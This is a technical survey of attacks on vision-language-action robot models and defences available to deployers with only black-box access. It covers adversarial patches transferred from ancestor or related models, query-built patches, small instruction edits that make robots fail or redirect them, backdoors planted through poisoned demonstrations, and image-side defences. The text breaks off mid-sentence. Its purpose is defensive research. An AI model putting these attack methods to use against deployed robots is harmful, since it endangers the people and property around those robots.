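# Defending robot foundation models with only black-box access

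## Robot foundation models and the access a deployer has

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that controls or plans for many kinds of robot across many tasks. It takes an instruction in ordinary language and images from the robot's cameras, and computes the movements, sometimes for objects that never appeared in its robot training data. A conventional factory robot instead repeats a program that an engineer wrote for a single job. Robot foundation models became popular in July 2023, when Google announced a model called RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces most of today's models to RT-2's design. Google started with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations. Human workers had recorded these over 17 months by steering 13 robots remotely.

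RT-2 was too large for the computer on the robot, so Google ran it in a data centre and sent commands to the robot over a network. Many of its successors still run that way, but now one company, the provider, often trains and serves the model, while another, the deployer, uses it to control a robot. The deployer sends images and instructions and receives actions. It usually cannot read or change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or find out what the training data contained.

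Most published methods for making robot foundation models robust assume that the defender has access to the model's internals. A deployer with a closed model has to determine which of those methods still work, what can replace the rest, and how much assurance the resulting defense provides.

### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that turns camera images, an instruction and proprioception into motor commands. Proprioception is the robot's measurement of its own joint positions and forces, independent of the cameras. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a typical interface, which takes text, images and numerical proprioception as input and outputs robot actions as numbers.

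The model turns images and an instruction into movement using three components. A vision encoder cuts each image into small squares and converts each square into a vector. A language backbone, usually taken from a vision-language model pretrained on web-scale data, processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction. In each of its layers, an attention mechanism computes how strongly every image square and word should influence every other, and the layer outputs an updated set of vectors, called the hidden states. An action head converts the last hidden states into movement. Designs differ most in the action head, which affects what an outsider could observe.

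RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, use discrete action tokens. The designers divide the range of each dimension of movement into 256 intervals, and the model predicts an interval number in the way a language model predicts a word. Lee gives a sample output, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". After a leading flag, three numbers position the gripper, three rotate it and the last one opens or closes it. If a dimension runs from $a_{min}$ to $a_{max}$, the number $k$ stands for roughly

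$$a = a_{min} + \frac{k + 0.5}{256}(a_{max} - a_{min}),$$

so a range of 10 centimetres gives steps of about 0.4 millimetres. Before it settles on a number, the model assigns a probability to each of the 256 candidates, and the probability of the whole action is the product of these along the sequence. A provider could return those probabilities with almost no extra work.

The π0 and π0.5 models of Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google roboticists co-founded, use flow matching to generate continuous numbers. In training, the developers take a demonstrated stretch of motion $A$, draw random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape, and mix them as $A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Given the mixture and the current observation $o$, the network learns to predict the direction $A - \varepsilon$ that leads from noise to motion. At run time it starts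 from pure noise and takes a handful of small steps,

$$A_{\tau+\delta} = A_\tau + \delta\, v(A_\tau, o),$$

where $v$ is the learned direction. No table of probabilities drops out of this procedure. Anyone who wants the likelihood of a given motion must compute it from the derivatives of $v$, which requires the inside of the model. On the other hand, the randomness of the sampling sits almost entirely in the starting noise, so a provider that let users fix that noise would make the output close to repeatable.

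RT-2 produced one action per call and needed dozens of calls for a task as simple as moving a can. Newer VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one call. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, photographs the scene again and sends the new images, which closes the control loop. This loop lets the model correct its mistakes, but it also lets them grow, because each wrong movement changes what the next image shows. After a few wrong movements, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covered.

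Executing actions in chunks also delays the robot's response to changes in the scene. Fifty actions at 50 commands per second last one second. If the robot executes them all, a hand that enters the scene just after the last photograph doesn't affect the motion until the next call. A slow connection adds to the delay. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, the robot uses up ten commands while it waits. A defence that needs twenty model outputs for every image has to fit twenty calls, in parallel or in sequence, into the duration of one chunk.

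### Models that plan in words

An embodied-reasoning model interprets the scene and plans in language, and leaves the motor commands to another model or controller. Google's current one is Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how a developer declares a VLA or a navigation interface as a tool. The reasoning model monitors the video stream and selects which tool to call next, and the tool moves the robot. In their demonstration, the model calls the existing navigation and arm interfaces of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to make it fetch a snack.

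A deployer's software can read a planner's text output and reject it before the robot moves. A VLA outputs joint or gripper values without a stated reason, and it is hard to tell dangerous values from harmless ones without working out where they would put the arm. When a deployer uses the planner's text as the VLA's instruction, whatever corrupted the planner also reaches the VLA.

### Five kinds of access

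With query access, the deployer can only send inputs and receive actions, repeatedly if time and cost allow. With score access, the deployer also receives the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs. With hosted fine-tuning, the deployer uploads demonstrations and the provider trains a private version of the model, but the deployer never sees its weights. Internal access lets the deployer read hidden states, attention or gradients while the model runs (a gradient measures how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly). With weight access, the deployer has the model's parameters and can change them freely.

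These kinds of access are only partly ordered. Having the weights in usable form more or less includes the rest, since a deployer who has them can run the model locally, read its hidden states, and compute any score its architecture permits. The more limited kinds don't necessarily include one another. A company that uploads two hundred demonstrations to a fine-tuning service can change the model's behavior but may never receive any probabilities. A company that receives only probabilities can see when the model gives two grasps similar probabilities, but can't train it to choose the right one. A provider could also expose hidden states while forbidding training.

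Two smaller permissions apply to all five. One is to stay on a fixed version of the model. The other is to fix the random seed, the number that determines the sampling, so that the same input gives the same output. Without them, a deployer who sees different behaviour on Tuesday than on Monday cannot easily tell whether the model has changed or the difference is ordinary sampling noise.

### What the products of late 2026 allow

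Physical Intelligence opened a beta of its programming interface on 13 October 2026. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a workflow in which a developer uploads data, fine-tunes a model on machines the company manages, and runs the result through a hosted gateway. Developers therefore have query access and hosted fine-tuning. After four days of iteration, one early user, Almond, had a model that its two-armed robot uses to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Another partner, Actor, runs a larger machine, an autonomous wheel loader that fills dump trucks on a commercial site in Utah with no operator on board.

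Google DeepMind sets different access terms for each model in its Gemini Robotics family. Its most capable VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced on 10 November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Companies that want to test it join a waitlist (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The July version went to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A partner would be wise to plan for query access alone until its contract grants more.

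Anyone can query the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, but only partners have access to the part of the system that moves the arm. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that the planner is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and returns text. The specification in Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* covers calls to external functions, structured output and visible length limits, but does not list tuning.

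The access a deployer has to Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is harder to determine. The model is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, and Google DeepMind distributes it only to what it calls trusted testers. According to Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, the software kit that accompanies the model family, these testers can upload data, request a fine-tuning run, download the resulting checkpoint (the saved model file) and serve it themselves. The kit's description mentions the On-Device model without a version number, but Google DeepMind intends the kit to support the whole series, so testers can probably do the same with On-Device 2.

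A tester therefore has more access than a customer of a cloud service. The tester can run as many queries as the hardware allows, with no network between the model and the motors, on a file that stays the same until the tester replaces it. Google DeepMind does not state in the kit's description or the model card whether the tester can also read the parameters in that file, and being able to run the file does not guarantee it. Until a tester has confirmed that the parameters are readable, the cautious classification is local query access with hosted fine-tuning, which excludes methods that need hidden states or gradients.

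Some robot foundation models have open weights. OpenVLA's weights are public, and Physical Intelligence's *openpi* code repository supplies base checkpoints for the company's earlier models. Anyone who downloads them has everything a white-box method could require, except information about how the training went. Physical Intelligence reports that the model it offers through its interface needs less data for fine-tuning and performs better than its predecessors, and the company plans to keep offering its newest models that way. At present, the model that works best is seldom one that a deployer can examine.

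None of the closed robot services among these is documented as returning scores. Google's general interface for its Gemini models, described in Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, has a field for log-probabilities, the usual form in which language models report scores, but the field no longer works for recent models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was intended, and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". ER 2 derives from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the restriction very likely covers it too, though the reply does not name it.

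In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer described a request for the scores that worked one day and returned an error the next. A deployer whose alarm depended on those scores would have lost the alarm at the same time.

Google Cloud accepts a seed for Gemini models and promises a "best effort" to repeat the same response, but doesn't guarantee it. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, Google Cloud warns that responses may vary slightly. The ER 2 specification doesn't list a seed, and the workflow Physical Intelligence describes has no step for setting one. A deployer should therefore treat every closed robot model as a random function and estimate its behaviour from repeated calls.

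### What can go wrong

The most common threat involves no attacker. A VLA that works well in the rooms and with the objects it was trained on can fail with unfamiliar ones, and Google DeepMind lists this as a known limitation of On-Device 2. The company adapted the model to two robots it had not been trained on, the Dexmate and the SO101. With the largest amount of new data tried, the success rate (the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task) reached 75.6% on the Dexmate and 53.3% on the SO101, up from 33.3% and 6.7% for the previous version. The model has improved quickly, but even without any attack it still failed in about a quarter of attempts on the Dexmate and nearly half on the SO101.

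An attacker can alter the scene or the instruction. The best-studied way to alter the scene is with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes the model act wrongly when placed in the camera's view. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can design the patch on a public model and use it against a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack. An altered instruction may come from a user, an upstream planner, or a sign in the room that the planner reads and treats as a command.

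A deployer with a closed model can find out less about compromised training than about any other threat. An attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the robot otherwise performs normally. The backdoor could come from poisoned examples in the provider's robot data or in the demonstrations that the deployer uploads for hosted fine-tuning, perhaps after buying them from a contractor. It could also come from the ancestor model, the public vision-language model that the provider fine-tuned to make the VLA.

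The last threat comes from the provider. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to rapidly update the models behind its interface as an advantage, which it is for capability. But a deployer who spent a month testing before an update has tested a model that is no longer in service. Google announced in its developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, that ER 1.6 would shut down at the end of August 2026. Its successor, ER 2, had come out on 30 July, so customers had about a month to test it. Outages are also a threat. Physical Intelligence reports that some of its early users had trouble with network connectivity, and a robot that loses its connection halfway through a lift needs a safe way to stop.

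These threats call for different evidence. Repeated trials under normal conditions can estimate how often a robot fails by accident. They give almost no information about attacks, because an attacker looks for a pattern or phrase that normal operation would not produce. A provider's update can also suddenly invalidate the trial results.

### What LIBERO measures

Researchers have tested most VLA attacks and defences in simulation. LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated household-style tasks for robot arms, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Its developers released it in 2023, originally to study how robots retain old skills while learning new ones. VLA research mostly uses 40 of the tasks, in four groups of ten. The first three groups vary the layout, the objects and the goal respectively, and the fourth contains longer tasks. Researchers commonly fine-tune the model on demonstrations of these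 same tasks, then run each task 50 times, for 500 attempts per group.

The simulator counts an attempt as a success if the goal condition holds before time runs out. A robot that sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the bowl scores the same as one that does not, so a LIBERO success rate measures task completion and is weak evidence of safety. The tests also closely resemble the training, which makes LIBERO a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar kitchens. Several VLAs now exceed 95% on these tests, and this high baseline makes the damage from an attack easy to see. Small differences in success rate may be due to chance. If the true rate is 90%, the result of 500 independent attempts will fall within about 2.6 percentage points of it about 95% of the time.

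### Training-free is not black-box

Defences are often advertised as training-free, meaning that they leave the model's weights unchanged, but they often still need access to the model's internals. For example, one such defence finds the image squares to which the model assigns suspiciously high attention and suppresses them during the computation. A deployer who only receives actions cannot use it, because it has to read the attention values and intervene between the layers. A black-box defence uses only the inputs sent to the model, the actions returned, and anything the deployer can measure for itself, such as proprioception.

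The two properties, training-free and black-box, are independent. Blurring every image before sending it is both. Training a separate network to clean the images is not training-free, but it still needs only query access to the VLA. Hosted fine-tuning on deliberately altered demonstrations changes the VLA's own weights, although the deployer never sees them. Judging whether a published method is usable requires checking both what it reads and what it modifies, because its label covers at most one of the two.

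The main families of white-box methods fare as follows.

| Method family | How it works | Access it assumes | What a deployer without that access can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Retrains the model on inputs altered to cause errors | Weights, plus gradients to find the alterations | Hosted fine-tuning on altered demonstrations |
| Attention masking | Suppresses image regions that draw abnormal attention | Internal access | Covering or repainting regions before sending the image |
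| Probes on hidden states | A small classifier predicts failure or attack from hidden states | Internal access | A monitor on images, actions and proprioception |
| Weight inspection | Searches the parameters for traces of a backdoor | Weight access | Behavioural tests with candidate triggers |

The substitutes in the last column are different methods from the originals, so results for the originals do not carry over to them. For example, a probe's success at catching failures from hidden states is not evidence that a monitor on actions would catch the same ones.

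The table also simplifies, because some methods need access to a model's internals only while they are being built. A deployer could use the gradients of π0.5 to train an image cleaner and then place it in front of a closed model, where it needs only the images. Whether the cleaner would protect the closed model depends on how similarly the two models respond to the same altered image. An attacker who designs a patch on π0.5 to use against the closed model relies on the same similarity.

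## Attack experiments that need no access to the target model

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute how each pixel of a patch affects the robot's error and adjust the pattern until the error is as large as possible. Hiding the weights rules out this method, which is the most convenient one. Researchers have instead obtained the information from the public model the target was derived from, from a related VLA with open weights, and from the target's own responses to thousands of queries. Patches built on public models have broken some robot models and barely affected others. Patches built from queries broke both of the models they were tested on.

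### Patches built on the public ancestor

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the least access and information. The attacker tries to make a robot fail at its task by placing a patch in the camera's view. They have the target VLA's ancestor VLM and a public set of images and instructions that resemble robot tasks. They have never queried the target, do not know its action format, and have no other VLA to practise on.

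There is good reason to expect this to work anyway, because the set of robot demonstrations used for fine-tuning is much smaller and narrower than the ancestor's original training set. Most of what the ancestor learned about recognising objects and connecting them to words should survive, along with its weaknesses. Pang and colleagues designed patches to attack both abilities. One kind distorts the ancestor's internal description of the whole image, including the parts the patch doesn't cover. Another removes the traces of whatever the instruction refers to, such as the object and its position. A third aims to do both.

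They pasted the patches at random positions in LIBERO's camera images, with each patch covering 5% of the image, and ran the usual 500 attempts per task group. Two of the three target models, OpenVLA and another open model called UniVLA, are built on the vision-language model Prismatic-7B. The third, π0.5, is built on Google's PaliGemma-3B. The average success rates were as follows.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
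|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Combined patch, built on the ancestor | 33.2% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

OpenVLA lost about 36 points with the patch built on its ancestor and 20 with random noise of the same size, so building the patch on the ancestor accounts for the other 16. For UniVLA, it accounts for about 22 of 47 points. Both models therefore inherited a weakness, but they also perform badly with almost any patch in view.

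The inherited part of the damage was greatest where the robot had to locate an object precisely. In the tasks that vary the layout, OpenVLA succeeded in 39% of attempts with the combined patch and 66.2% with noise. The gap was only about 8 percentage points in the long tasks, which go wrong for many other reasons. The attacker also needed to know little about the robot's surroundings. Patches that Pang and colleagues built with BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots, did about as much damage in the simulator as patches built with LIBERO's own images.

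The attack was much weaker when the patch was built on a model from which OpenVLA does not descend. Pang and colleagues tested two such models. LLaVA-1.5 has the same language backbone as Prismatic-7B but a different vision encoder, and its patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 43.78%, about a third of the effect of the ancestor's patch. PaliGemma differs from Prismatic-7B in both components, and its patch left the success rate at 48.73%, practically the same as noise. The vision encoder seems to matter more than the language backbone, though three models are few to generalise from.

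π0.5 resisted even the patch built on its true ancestor. Its success rate was one point lower than with noise, a gap that chance could easily produce. Pang and colleagues give two reasons for this. Physical Intelligence changed a large fraction of PaliGemma's parameters when it trained π0.5, so the features that a patch disturbs in the ancestor no longer line up with those in the VLA. And π0.5 generates its motions by flow matching, whose repeated denoising steps may smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the motors.

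Both reasons are plausible, but Pang and colleagues did not test them separately, and some other results fit them poorly. UADA, an older kind of patch that maximises the error in the predicted action, reduced π0.5's success to 82.9% when they built it on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor and a different action head. If only descent mattered, that patch should have been the weaker one. Small edits to the instruction also work very reliably against π0.5 despite its flow matching, as the instruction experiments below show. π0.5 barely reacted to noise or a grey square, so part of its resistance may come simply from depending less on any one region of the image.

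### Patches built on a related robot model

An attacker who has an open VLA from the same family as the target can do much more damage. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a patch called UPA-RFAS on OpenVLA and used it against OpenVLA-OFT, which is derived from OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe. Average success on LIBERO fell from 98.25% to 5.75% with a patch built on simulated recordings, and to 40.25% with one built on real-world recordings. The same method had little effect on π0, which comes from another family. Success fell from 92% to 86% with the simulated recordings and to 83.5% with the real-world ones. Some of that loss may come simply from the patch covering part of the scene, since the comparison includes no random patch as a control.

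Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why patches transfer. Suppose that the target's visual features are roughly a linear function of the public model's, with matrix $A$, plus a remainder that the patch changes by at most $\varepsilon$. If the patch shifts the public model's features by $\Delta z$, it shifts the target's features by some $\Delta g$ with

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon,$$

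where $\sigma_{min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. A large enough disturbance in the public model then has to disturb the target as well. When Lu and colleagues fitted such a linear map between two models, it explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features.

The inequality gives no useful bound if $\sigma_{min}(A)$ is close to zero, and it concerns features, not failed tasks. But it does show why secrecy is a weak protection here, since hiding the weights doesn't change $A$. Only training that makes the target's features differ from those of public models changes $A$, and a provider could train that way whether or not it publishes the weights.

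In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) expected every VLA to find its own arm in the image before planning a motion, so they attacked that step. Their patch suppresses the features of the real arm and itself resembles an arm. They built it on OpenVLA and tested it on 12 models, four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. With a patch built on real-world recordings, the average failure rate was 63.68%.

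The failure rates behind that average varied widely between models. The OpenVLA versions failed almost every time and the UniVLA versions failed in 73.5% of attempts on average, but the CronusVLA versions failed in only 17.8%, compared with about 8% with no patch. CronusVLA's use of several successive frames or its continuous motion outputs could explain its resistance, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

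Fu and colleagues also tried an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm. It made one version of OpenVLA fail in 66.2% of attempts, compared with 26.8% for random noise. This is good evidence that OpenVLA relies on seeing its arm. The evidence is much weaker for the other two models, which the picture hardly affected.

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, a patch that disrupts the match between the vectors for the image and those for the instruction. An attacker can make the patch without the language backbone or any knowledge of the model's design, but the results depend heavily on where the attacker gets those vectors. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) optimised EDPA patches for OpenVLA on one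 group of LIBERO tasks, and its success rate fell to 1% or less in all four groups. When Pang and colleagues adapted EDPA to the vision-language model from which OpenVLA was built, OpenVLA still succeeded in 46.2% of attempts, barely worse than with noise. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that an open VLA from the target's family is far more useful to an attacker than the vision-language model behind it.

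Wang and colleagues compared the visual features of clean and patched images and found that these attacks, despite their different designs, all distorted the model's visual representation of the robot. UPA-RFAS and UADA patches produced robot-like features at the position of the patch. VLA-Hijack weakened the features at the position of the real arm and disturbed those across much of the rest of the image.

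Lu and colleagues, however, write that their patch avoids mimicking objects. They were describing the printed pattern, while Wang and colleagues measured features inside the model, so both could be right. Wang and colleagues base a defence on the fact that a patch cannot change what the robot's joint sensors measure.

### What the provider's logs record

A provider can look for attackers in its query logs, because building an attack by trial and error requires sending the model many slightly different versions of the same image, which customers rarely do. An attacker who works on an ancestor of the target model or a related open model does all of this on a private computer. The provider first receives the patch in a photograph from the deployer's own camera, sent from the deployer's account at the robot's normal rate. If the provider stores images, the patch is in them, but the log contains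 no suspicious queries and no trace of the attacker. Pang and colleagues conclude that detection has to come from the camera images or the robot itself.

Building a patch from queries alone is much more conspicuous. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, which searches for a natural-looking picture. Its black-box form uses only the actions the target returns. It made OpenVLA fail in 86% of attempts, or 79.3% with patches built on real-world recordings, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary picture. It made π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, fail every time, while a UPA-RFAS patch made π0-FAST fail in 26% of attempts, hardly more than the 20.8% for an ordinary picture.

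DURA's default budget for each patch is 100 rounds of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries. A robot that called its model once a second would need 57 hours to send that many. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, and Han and colleagues report that a quarter of the budget already gives a fairly high failure rate, but the provider could still notice the queries. When a model is kept secret, attackers can therefore either develop the attack on public models, which leaves no trace but may not transfer to the target, or query the target itself, which fits the attack to it better but lets the provider count the queries.

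### Small edits to the instruction

An attacker who can change the robot's instruction does not need a patch. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit instructions so that a robot fails, wastes time or breaks constraints. It learned from π0.5's behaviour on some LIBERO tasks, without using π0.5's gradients. The researchers then tested the attack on other tasks, with π0.5 and five models not used in training.

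| Model | Success with the original instruction | Success with the edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 98.3% | 83.3% |
| X-VLA | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Average | 93.9% | 73.3% |

The edits that caused these failures changed 13 characters on average. They did the most harm in the group of tasks where the goal varies but the scene stays similar, so the robot depends on the words to know what to do. Average success in that group fell from 100% to 51.1%, compared with a drop of about 9 points in the groups that vary the layout or the objects.

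Separate attackers, trained for the other two aims, made the robots' action sequences 55% longer and raised the number of constraint violations by 33%. Their edits were larger, averaging 122 and 64 characters respectively. The violation count includes collisions, excessive force, joint-limit violations and abnormally large actions. It averaged 618 per attempt before any attack, or more than three per action, so most of these violations cannot have been accidents in the ordinary sense.

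Each model also made only 60 attempts, so a success rate of 80% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The average over the six models is more reliable than their ranking.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do what an attacker chooses. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. In one of their examples, the instruction still appears to tell the robot to put a bowl on the stove, but the robot puts it on a plate. The successful edits changed about three characters of the instruction and never named the attacker's goal. Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of the episodes they tried. The most vulnerable model was π0.5, even though it is so resistant to patches. Within π0.5, they found the effect in the model's representation of the misspelt destination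 word.

This attacker has considerable advantages. The search tests candidate instructions on the target model itself, in the same scene, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only episodes in which the model could already perform both tasks when asked directly. They acknowledge that assuming query access may overstate what an attacker can do to a fully locked-down robot.

Researchers without access to the weights have also jailbroken robots controlled by language models, getting them to carry out harmful instructions they should refuse.

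### How much secrecy protects a closed robot

None of these experiments attacked a closed commercial robot model. Most of the targets were open models, and the strongest patch results come from OpenVLA, released in 2024, and its close relatives. In Pang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed nearly a third of the time even with no patch in view. The π models resisted transferred patches much better, so a current closed model would not necessarily fail as badly as OpenVLA did. Newer models may still be vulnerable to other attacks, as π0.5 was to a few changed letters.

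Nearly all the numbers also come from simulation, where software pastes the patch straight into the image. A real patch has to work after printing, under glare and from awkward angles. It also has to be large. If the camera's view is one metre wide, a square patch covering 5% of the image is about 22 centimetres across, so somebody may well remove it.

The results on real robots favor the attacker, but the tests were small. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. Han and colleagues showed that a Franka arm placing bread in a basket stopped when their printed patch appeared, resumed when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back. Puthumanaillam and colleagues reproduced their redirections on a small desktop arm. A failed task is also not necessarily dangerous, since freezing may be the safest outcome available.

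For a closed model whose ancestor is secret, the most relevant evidence comes from the experiments with the wrong ancestor. They suggest that secrecy helps, and Pang and colleagues agree that it would shrink the attack surface considerably. It helps most when the ancestor is also closed. Google's planner ER 2, for example, derives from Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose weights are not public, so an attacker has no ancestor to optimise on. Physical Intelligence, however, has published the weights of earlier models. If its hosted model still resembles them, attacks optimised on them could work as well as those optimised on OpenVLA did against OpenVLA-OFT. None of the experiments above tested this.

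Keeping the name of a public ancestor secret gives weaker protection. The three VLAs in Pang and colleagues' study derive from only two ancestors, so an attacker with repeated access to the robot's surroundings could prepare a patch for each likely ancestor and try them in turn. A former employee could also reveal the name, or a technical report could include it by mistake. Concealing the ancestor doesn't protect against attacks that use queries. Anyone who can open an account with the provider can query its model, though perhaps not the private version that a particular deployer has fine-tuned.

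Concealing a VLA's ancestor also makes testing harder for the deployer. Pang and colleagues propose a shared bank of test patches for each ancestor, which could serve every VLA that descends from it. A deployer who doesn't know the ancestor can't tell which bank to use. They can build patches on every plausible candidate and paste them into their own images, but if the robot withstands them all, the right ancestor may not have been among the candidates.

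## Experiments with defences on camera images and instructions

A deployer who cannot change the model can still change its inputs, because every image and instruction passes through the deployer's own software before it reaches the provider. That software can clean an image, reject an instruction or stop the robot. Some published defences that work at this point need only the image. Others use the model's attention, features or probabilities to decide which part of the image to edit, so they need more than query access.

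### Compressing and blurring images

The simplest defence is to compress the image. JPEG describes each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength $F$ of each pattern by a step size $Q$ and rounds the result,

$$F_q = \mathrm{round}(F/Q),$$

so that weak patterns, mostly the fine ones, become zero. A lower quality setting means larger steps and less detail. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed JPEG as a defence for image classifiers, on the reasoning that adversarial noise is often too fine for people to see, and that JPEG discards exactly such detail. It requires no knowledge of the model or the attack, and a deployer who sends images over a network probably compresses them anyway.

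Patches are harder to remove this way, because the attacker doesn't have to hide them and can use large, strong shapes that survive compression. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compressed or blurred every patched image before OpenVLA received it. OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of attempts with no defence, 79.2% with JPEG at quality 60 and 80.2% with blur. Han and colleagues compressed images containing their natural-looking patches as far as JPEG quality 10. OpenVLA still failed in 90% of attempts and π0-FAST in all of them, compared with 23% and 14% with no attack. Adding noise or reducing the number of colour levels helped even less.

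Strong JPEG compression did work against one attack. *DRIFT* (2026) presents patches that disrupt the denoising steps of flow-matching VLAs. At a JPEG quality of about 50 or lower, the patches succeeded in at most 12% of attempts in three of the four LIBERO task groups, which may be because they depend on finer detail than the other patches. But when the attacker included JPEG in the optimisation, their success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. Compression takes so little compute that a deployer may as well test it, but it doesn't justify much confidence against an attacker who expects it.

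### Finding a patch and painting over it

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for object detectors that tries to locate the patch from the image alone, using two properties that most patches share. A patch has little to do with the scene around it, and often differs from it in image quality because it came from a different source. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Slide a small window across the image and compute the mutual information between each window and its neighbours above, below, left and right. Mutual information measures how much knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another.
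2. Recompress the image at several JPEG qualities and record how much each pixel changes. Regions that were originally compressed differently change by different amounts.
3. Rescale the two resulting maps and add them with fixed weights.
4. Set everything below a threshold to zero, with the threshold adapted to each image, then remove isolated dots and fill small holes.
5. Run the Segment Anything Model, a public model that outlines every object and region in an image. Select each outlined region if a large enough share of its area lies in the suspicious part of the map.
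6. Paint the selected regions black and send the image on.

None of PAD's steps use the robot model, so it would work with any closed VLA. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested PAD on OpenVLA with UADA patches placed in the background of LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA never succeeded without a defence, but succeeded in 40.83% of 240 attempts with PAD.

Most of the remaining loss seems to come from painting the wrong areas. PAD's painted area and the true patch overlapped by only 37.69% of their combined area. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the patch with a grey square of the same size, OpenVLA succeeded in 67.92% of attempts, almost the same as the 68.75% with no patch. A defence that located the patch exactly could therefore recover nearly all the lost performance, at least when the patch doesn't cover an object the robot needs.

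A printed patch may be harder for PAD than these simulated ones. The robot's camera photographs the patch with the rest of the scene, so both go through the same lens and compression, which should shrink the difference in quality that step 2 detects. Jing and colleagues report good results with physical patches, but for object detectors.

Jedi instead looks for regions with unusually high entropy (roughly, dense and unpredictable detail), and LGS looks for sharp local changes in brightness. Wang, Xu and Li measured how well each separates attacked images from clean ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Jedi averaged between 0.93 and 0.98 for every patch they tried, on both OpenVLA and π0, which is good for a method that uses only the image. LGS was inconsistent, with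 averages from 0.38 to 0.93 on OpenVLA.

Both methods fell to 0.5 when the attacker put a picture of a second robot arm in the scene. The picture looks like an ordinary object, so it has no unusual texture to detect. OpenVLA still failed in at least 93% of attempts with the picture in view.

### Comparing actions on altered images

A deployer with query access can also observe how changes to the image affect the robot model's output. Feature Squeezing, an older detection method, simplifies the image and raises an alarm if the output changes too much. In Wang, Xu and Li's tests, it averaged 0.90 to 0.93 for patches on OpenVLA. On π0, it scored 0.995 for VLA-Hijack patches but only 0.57 for UPA-RFAS and 0.71 for EDPA. Those two patches also did π0 much less harm, so some of the misses would have had little effect, and a detector that relies on the model's actions can hardly detect a patch that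 doesn't change them.

BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA") uses the same kind of comparison to decide what to remove. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, designed it to handle ordinary clutter and unfamiliar backgrounds. The method has four steps.

1. Send the first image and the instruction to a vision-language model, which lists the objects and backgrounds that don't matter for the task.
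2. Use a segmentation model to find the pixels of each listed region.
3. Blur one region at a time, or add noise if it is background, and compare the actions that the VLA returns for the altered and original images.
4. If the actions change by more than a threshold, remove the object and fill the gap with plausible background. For a background region, try neutral colours until the model stops reacting to it.

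The comparison in step 3 uses $K$ action chunks for each image, because the VLA's output is partly random. The sensitivity to region $r$ is the average distance between the movements,

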